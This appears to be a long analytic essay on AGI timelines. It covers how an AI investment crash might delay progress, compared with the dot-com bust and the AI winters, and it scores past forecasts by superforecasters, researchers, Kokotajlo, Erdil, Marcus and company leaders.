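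Telecom companies in the late 1990s thought internet traffic was growing tenfold a year when it was only doubling. After three years, that error would mean building for 125 times the actual traffic. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their value. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Internet use still grew, from about half of American adults in 2000 to about two thirds in 2005, and there was plenty of unused fiber to carry their traffic.

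AI companies would have less spare computing power if a crash came now, because Anthropic and others are still short of it. If the crash came in 2028, after builders had finished many more data centers, the surplus could be much larger.

The AI winters, two periods when funding for AI collapsed, are a different kind of precedent. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh report for the British government, which then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. The next year, the Pentagon's research agency canceled a $3 million-a-year speech recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University. Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. Many of these systems ran on specialized computers, and in 1987 the roughly half-billion-dollar market for those machines collapsed as ordinary workstations caught up. The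 second winter lasted into the 1990s.

Each winter lasted roughly six years but may have delayed AI by less. Researchers kept improving neural networks during the second one, and by 1989 a network could read handwritten zip codes. The field also needed much faster computers, which the computer industry kept developing without help from the AI field. AlexNet, the network that revived interest in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards designed for video games. A crash today could slow hardware progress more, because AI companies are now the main customers for the best chips and pay for much of their development.

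The AI winters also came after research had disappointed its funders, so they are a better guide to a crash that follows stalled progress in AI models than to one caused by interest rates or politics.

#### Do chips last long enough?

Track and fiber lasted for decades, but Shane Greenstein, a Harvard Business School professor quoted in Transformer, says AI data centers may have a useful life of only three to five years. He adds that their chips suit few other tasks and that many sites are far from users. Those are problems for an owner who wants to repurpose the building, but researchers training AI need exactly these chips. Distance doesn't matter much either. A reader of the article notes that a signal crosses the United States and returns in under a tenth of a second, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin an answer.

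Chip aging matters more, but it takes a few years to have much effect. Suppose chips last five years and the amount of computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold each year. About 60% of the installed total is less than a year old. If nobody bought another chip after the crash, 85% of today's computing power would still be running after three years, about 60% after four, and none after five. Research could continue on old chips through a short bust, but not through one as long as an AI winter.

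A data center's building, cooling and grid connection would still be useful after a crash. Telecom companies similarly spent much of their money on trenches and ducts, and could later put better fiber in them cheaply. These parts of a data center account for only about a fifth of its cost, but a company that inherits a grid connection can skip a wait that might otherwise take years.

### What could shorten or lengthen the delay

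A crash would help AGI research mainly by making computing cheaper. A company that had kept its cash could buy chips and half-finished data centers from bankrupt rivals, and hire their researchers. Weak demand could even speed up research for a while by freeing up chips. For example, if an AI company used 60% of its chips for customers and 40% for research, a one-third drop in customer use would let it raise its research computing by half, provided it could still pay for the chips.

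*Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble* predicts that a fall in share prices would slow progress only slightly. It also argues that if old chips became almost free, either AI would have turned out to have very few uses, or companies could keep expanding their computing as long as they had enough electricity. A reader asked how a crash could have so little effect when AI companies need so much capital. Another replied that the US or Chinese government could fund a project directly.

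At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, $50 billion a year would pay for 3.3 to 5 gigawatts, enough to keep one leading project going. But $50 billion is only about 7% of what the four largest builders are spending this year, so a government could rescue one laboratory much more easily than the whole boom. Government money also arrives slowly if a legislature has to approve it.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warns that a crash could accelerate China's rise. That would matter a great deal for who builds AGI first, but it would shorten the delay only if Chinese developers could match the pace American developers had kept before the crash. They would struggle to do that without large numbers of the best chips, and cheap second-hand chips wouldn't help them much if American export restrictions stayed in place.

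Politics could lengthen the delay. The sell-off of November 5 came two days after American voters "overwhelmingly rejected data centers" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data center capacity the US is expected to add in 2028, The Korea Times reports. If the whole world lost 30% of that year's additions, and computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold, the total would end the year 18% lower, a delay of less than three months. Cheaper loans wouldn't prevent this delay, because a company can't build without a permit. But Croucher suggests that slower building might calm the opposition, much of which comes from households with rising electricity bills.

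The effect of lost talent is harder to quantify. Researchers who lose their jobs can join another laboratory within weeks, but students who choose a different field may never come back. The loss would matter less if AI were already doing most of the research by then.

### Why people would disagree about the delay

Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027. Companies have already ordered most of the chips they will use by then, so a crash next spring might come too late to prevent it. A software-only singularity after that wouldn't need new chips. On this view, a crash might delay AGI by a few months or not at all.

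Erdil gives the software-only singularity less weight, and his median for full automation is 2040. If compute limits research, a two-year freeze could move that median by nearly two years, and a lasting slowdown could move it by much more. But markets would have more than a decade to recover, so new investment might make up part of the loss. A crash in 2027 would probably widen the gap between the two men's forecasts, even if they agreed on its cause.

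## How well have optimists and skeptics forecast so far?

Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree by a decade despite seeing much the same evidence, so it helps to check whose earlier forecasts came true. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI itself, because AGI hasn't arrived, but the dates have passed for many predictions about test scores, revenue, self-driving cars and politics. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI models could do and overestimated how much society and the physical world would change. The main exception is AI revenue, which they also underestimated.

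### How forecasters arrive at a date

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the main methods for the research organization RAND. (They disclose that language models did most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised it.)

One influential method compares computers with the brain. In a 2020 report for the grant maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra projected when developers would have enough computing power to match estimates based on the brain. The median was about 2050. The method assumes that this much computing is roughly enough for AGI, which nobody has shown, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. An error of a factor of 1,000 would move the date by ten years if effective compute doubled every year, or by three if it grew tenfold a year. Growth has been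 faster than Cotra assumed, and Sarma and colleagues report that such models give dates around 2030 when analysts update the trends.

A simpler method is to assume that a trend will continue, as people do with METR's time horizons. This is hard to beat over short periods. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that extended the current trend. But extending a trend can't predict when it will break, and forecasters still have to decide which point on it counts as AGI.

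Expert surveys rely on the people who build AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The 50% date for the full automation of labor was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers were reacting to the wording of the questions.

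Prediction platforms combine many people's forecasts and update them quickly. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. Consistent forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, so anyone who expects the date to keep moving earlier should already be forecasting an earlier one.

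Interest rates also distort forecasts of distant events in markets that use real money. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 14 years is worth about 50 cents today. Even a trader who is certain that AGI won't arrive by then shouldn't pay more than that, so the price could imply a 50% chance of AGI when every trader thinks the chance is zero.

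### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Forecasters can also divide the path to AGI into steps, estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the earlier ones do, and multiply those chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, did this with ten steps and got a 0.4% chance. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%.

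The first two columns below give their steps and estimates. The last column adds a hypothetical second route to each technical step, independent of the first and equally likely to work.

| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | With a second route |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 84% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 64% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 29% |
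| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% | 84% |
| Companies build enough chips and power plants | 46% | 71% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% | 90% |
| Depressions don't stop it | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 3.6% |

The multiplication should include only steps that can't be avoided. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will learn faster than humans because many skills take people years of practice, with each lesson building on the last. But a single AI could do those years of practice, and its developer could then copy the result to a million others. Adding a second route to each of five steps makes the final estimate about nine times higher.

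The estimate also depends on how closely the steps are linked. Two steps that each have a 50% chance will both succeed 25% of the time if they are unrelated, but 50% of the time if they depend on the same discovery. Multiplying the probabilities of the five technical steps gives 1.1%. If those steps were linked as closely as possible, success at the hardest would mean success at the other four, and the chance of all five would be 16%. With the other steps unchanged, the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to 6%.

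Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that their steps are general enough to cover many routes and that each estimate already assumes the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories far faster than we do today.

They probably didn't raise the estimates enough. In giving cheap operation a 16% chance, they assume that AI will do little to speed up hardware progress, even though by that step the world has AI that learns faster than people. They also rely on an estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, though they allow for a wide error. By that estimate, one AGI would need 22,000 to 220,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If the estimate is 10,000 times too high, it would need 2 to 22.

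Their target is also unusually hard to meet. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. An AI could match skilled people at every cognitive task and still fall short because robots were too expensive. To get a 10% chance from ten steps, a forecaster has to give each step a probability of about 79% on average. That is a good reason to doubt that transformative AGI will arrive by 2043, but only if all ten steps are necessary.

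### Forecasts that were too low

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that score in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters score 0.95 on this question and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

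Events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43, but the superforecasters also gave only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results AI achieved on three other tests. These four misses are closer to one or two large ones, because if AI improves faster than expected in general, the surprises will tend to come together. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000, which exaggerates how badly the superforecasters did because it repeats the mistake of treating linked events as independent.

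AI solved something like a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which surprised almost everyone. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for this was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Benjamin Todd, who has fairly short timelines, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, though Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

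Marcus is better known for a March 2022 essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If the title was a forecast that deep learning would soon stop improving, it was wrong within about a year. GPT-3 had scored about 43% in 2020 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. If Marcus meant only that larger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough, he may have been partly right, since much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, though the reasoning models it produced are still deep learning models.

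The most confident low forecast can't be scored yet. In late 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Earlier that year, the writer had pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people can solve but on which nearly all models then scored about zero. The writer argued that several more years of low scores would show slow progress toward AGI, while high scores would show a small step forward. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on the puzzles and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%.

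The puzzles therefore no longer support the forecast, though models may have learned the puzzle format more than general reasoning. The proofs of 2026 have also disproved the writer's claim that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. The writer's main argument, that AI needs vastly more data than people do to learn a skill, is still serious, but it can't justify such extreme odds. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 if it is, then the overall chance of AGI by 2032 is at least 1 in 500.

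### Forecasts that were too high

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Many others made similar mistakes. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were writing, although the data for this are limited.

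Around 2016, several large car companies promised that by 2021 they would have "Level 4" self-driving cars, which need no human driver within a defined area. Ari Allyn-Feuer, co-author of the 0.4% estimate, correctly predicted in 2016 that rare situations on the road would prevent this. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made similar errors about other physical technologies. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

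Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is the best-known success among the bold forecasts. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological blocs, and AI that shifted people's political views. These predictions were mostly wrong, according to Kokotajlo or Nardo.

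Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made more precise predictions in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to 70–90%. By November, though, AI seemed to be speeding up AI research more than the scenario had predicted. Forecasters with some of the shortest timelines in the field had also been too cautious about this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model that Lifland and colleagues used had put the chance of a speedup that large at less than 4%.

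The scenario predicted that by the end of 2026 the leading company would have revenue of $55 billion a year and be worth $2.5 trillion. Anthropic has passed the revenue figure, with a third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, but it is worth only about $1.4 trillion. A model behind the scenario also implied that AI would by then complete software tasks that take a person about three working weeks (120 hours) with 80% reliability. That looks far off, because Naam's extrapolation gives 27 hours in September and Todd considers his forecast of 6 hours by December on track.

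Company leaders have predicted even faster progress. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* lists Elon Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026, now a few weeks away. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of this at about 6%. Todd thinks company leaders have been only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. He estimates that what they said would take six months took six to 18 months.

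The table lists the forecasts that are easiest to compare, plus four others. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one of those four, the experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems.

| Who, and when | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 | Far too low |
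| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Scores kept rising | Wrong or too vague |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | September 2026 | Far too late |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030 | Reached soon after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute | Far too late |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July, according to Todd | Too low |
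| Most forecasters, 2025 | No large effect on GDP or employment by now | None so far | Right |
| Allyn-Feuer, 2016 | No Level 4 cars on or near the market by 2021 | None | Right |
| Forum writer, 2025 | Under 0.1% for AGI by the end of 2032 | Not yet known | Can't be scored |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Didn't happen | Far too early |
| Car companies, about 2016 | Level 4 cars by 2021 | Didn't happen | Too early |
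| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Chatbots, then reasoning models, then agents by 2026 | Happened | Right |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | An internet split into ideological blocs | Didn't happen | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | $55 billion of annualized revenue at the leading company by the end of 2026 | About $68 billion | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | Its companies still compete | Wrong |
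| Musk | AGI by the end of 2026 | None yet | Almost certainly wrong |

Skeptics forecast poorly when they named something AI models would not do, but well when they said cars, companies or the economy would change slowly. Dettmers's prediction about chips has so far fared poorly, like the predictions about models.

### What distorts the record

Kokotajlo's 2021 success is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember forecasts that came true, and if fifty people write detailed scenarios, one will probably look prophetic. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his skill because readers were already watching him when he published it. A complete list of someone's predictions also helps. The State of AI Report has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But that record is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

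The choice of period also matters, because progress was unusually fast during Todd's 18 months. Company leaders' forecasts would look less accurate in a comparison that began with the car companies' promises.

Forecasters often grade their own predictions, and small choices in method change the grade. When the AI Futures Project averaged its individual predictions instead of groups of them, its estimate of the pace of progress relative to *AI 2027* rose from about 65% to 75%. It had also published an incorrect graph of time horizons. By early 2026, progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed but 104% as fast as the forecasters' model had actually implied.

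Both sides can shift the definition of AGI after the fact. An AI company could declare that it has reached AGI by choosing an easy definition, and a critic can reply to each new ability that it was never a sign of intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the AI he expects as performing like a Nobel laureate in several fields. AI's results in mathematics arguably meet that standard in one field, so both optimists and skeptics can cite them. Even *AI 2027* is easy to misread. It added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was its single most likely year and that its median dates were later, so AGI in 2030 would not prove it wrong.

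In one question, the organizers of the 2022 tournament dealt with this by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answer will be clear, but it will partly reflect Bostrom's own definition of AGI.

Asking people to predict other people's opinions creates further confusion. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 30% of a panel to call it fast, so the 30% isn't their estimate of the chance of fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a question of this kind, and it revised its report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it had presented the answers.

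#### Who the forecasters know

Agreement among forecasters is much weaker evidence if they all take their views from one another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 forecasters, recruited mostly through one group's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines that outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their average opinion reflects that community more than experts in general.

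The AI Futures Project's forecasters also influence each other, as do skeptics who mostly read other skeptics. In August, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he estimated how quickly AI was speeding up programmers. He was struck that three methods of forecasting an Automated Coder gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked numbers that fit its existing views.

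#### Who gains from the forecast

Company leaders who expect AGI soon can use that expectation to raise money. Investors see the companies' spending as a sign that the forecast is credible, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the spending and the forecast come largely from the same companies. A company may also spend heavily only because it fears that a competitor will reach AGI first. Investors who already own AI shares benefit when others believe in short timelines.

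Critics have incentives too. Someone who earns a living criticizing AI hype in newsletters, books or talks could lose much of their audience by changing their mind. Forecasters who warn of imminent superintelligence also attract readers and donations.

Still, people's forecasts don't always match their financial interests. Ted Sanders was working at OpenAI when he co-wrote the 0.4% estimate, which is far from his employer's message. A forecaster's interests are a reason to check the argument more carefully, but they don't refute it.

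Companies can also influence the tests used to judge forecasts. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The Llama 4 model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. A forecaster may therefore predict a high score correctly but still misjudge what the model can do.

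### Does skill at predicting test scores carry over to AGI?

Epoch AI describes forecasters who predicted AI test scores well but were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion. For the end of 2025, their median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, they expected a score of 1.1, and the result was 1.13. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

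Accuracy on forecasting tests has not shown whether people with short or long AGI timelines are right. Forecasters who expected machines to outperform workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risks.

Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Erdil has argued for long timelines partly because he thinks benchmarks are a weak guide to whether AI can replace workers. If a model scores 94% on FrontierMath, as one did by September 2026, Kokotajlo can count that as progress toward automated research, while Erdil can accept the score without changing his forecast date much. The AI Futures Project has a version of this problem in its own model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*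 says that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

AGI also depends on the slowest skill to reach human level, whereas most forecasts of test scores concern skills that are already improving quickly. Suppose AGI requires ten skills, and each has an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2030. If the skills are unrelated, the chance that all ten do so is 11%. If one general improvement in learning would bring all ten to human level, the chance could be as high as 80%. A forecaster could be right about every skill with a good test and still not know which figure is closer.

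Nardo gives another reason to expect less from the forecasters with the best records. They earned their reputations by taking steady trends in computing and test scores seriously when others didn't. The arrival of AGI now also depends on whether the United States and China negotiate, how voters respond to job losses, and whether a conflict over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. These forecasters can't predict such events by extrapolating steady trends, and they have been wrong about politics much more often than about technology.
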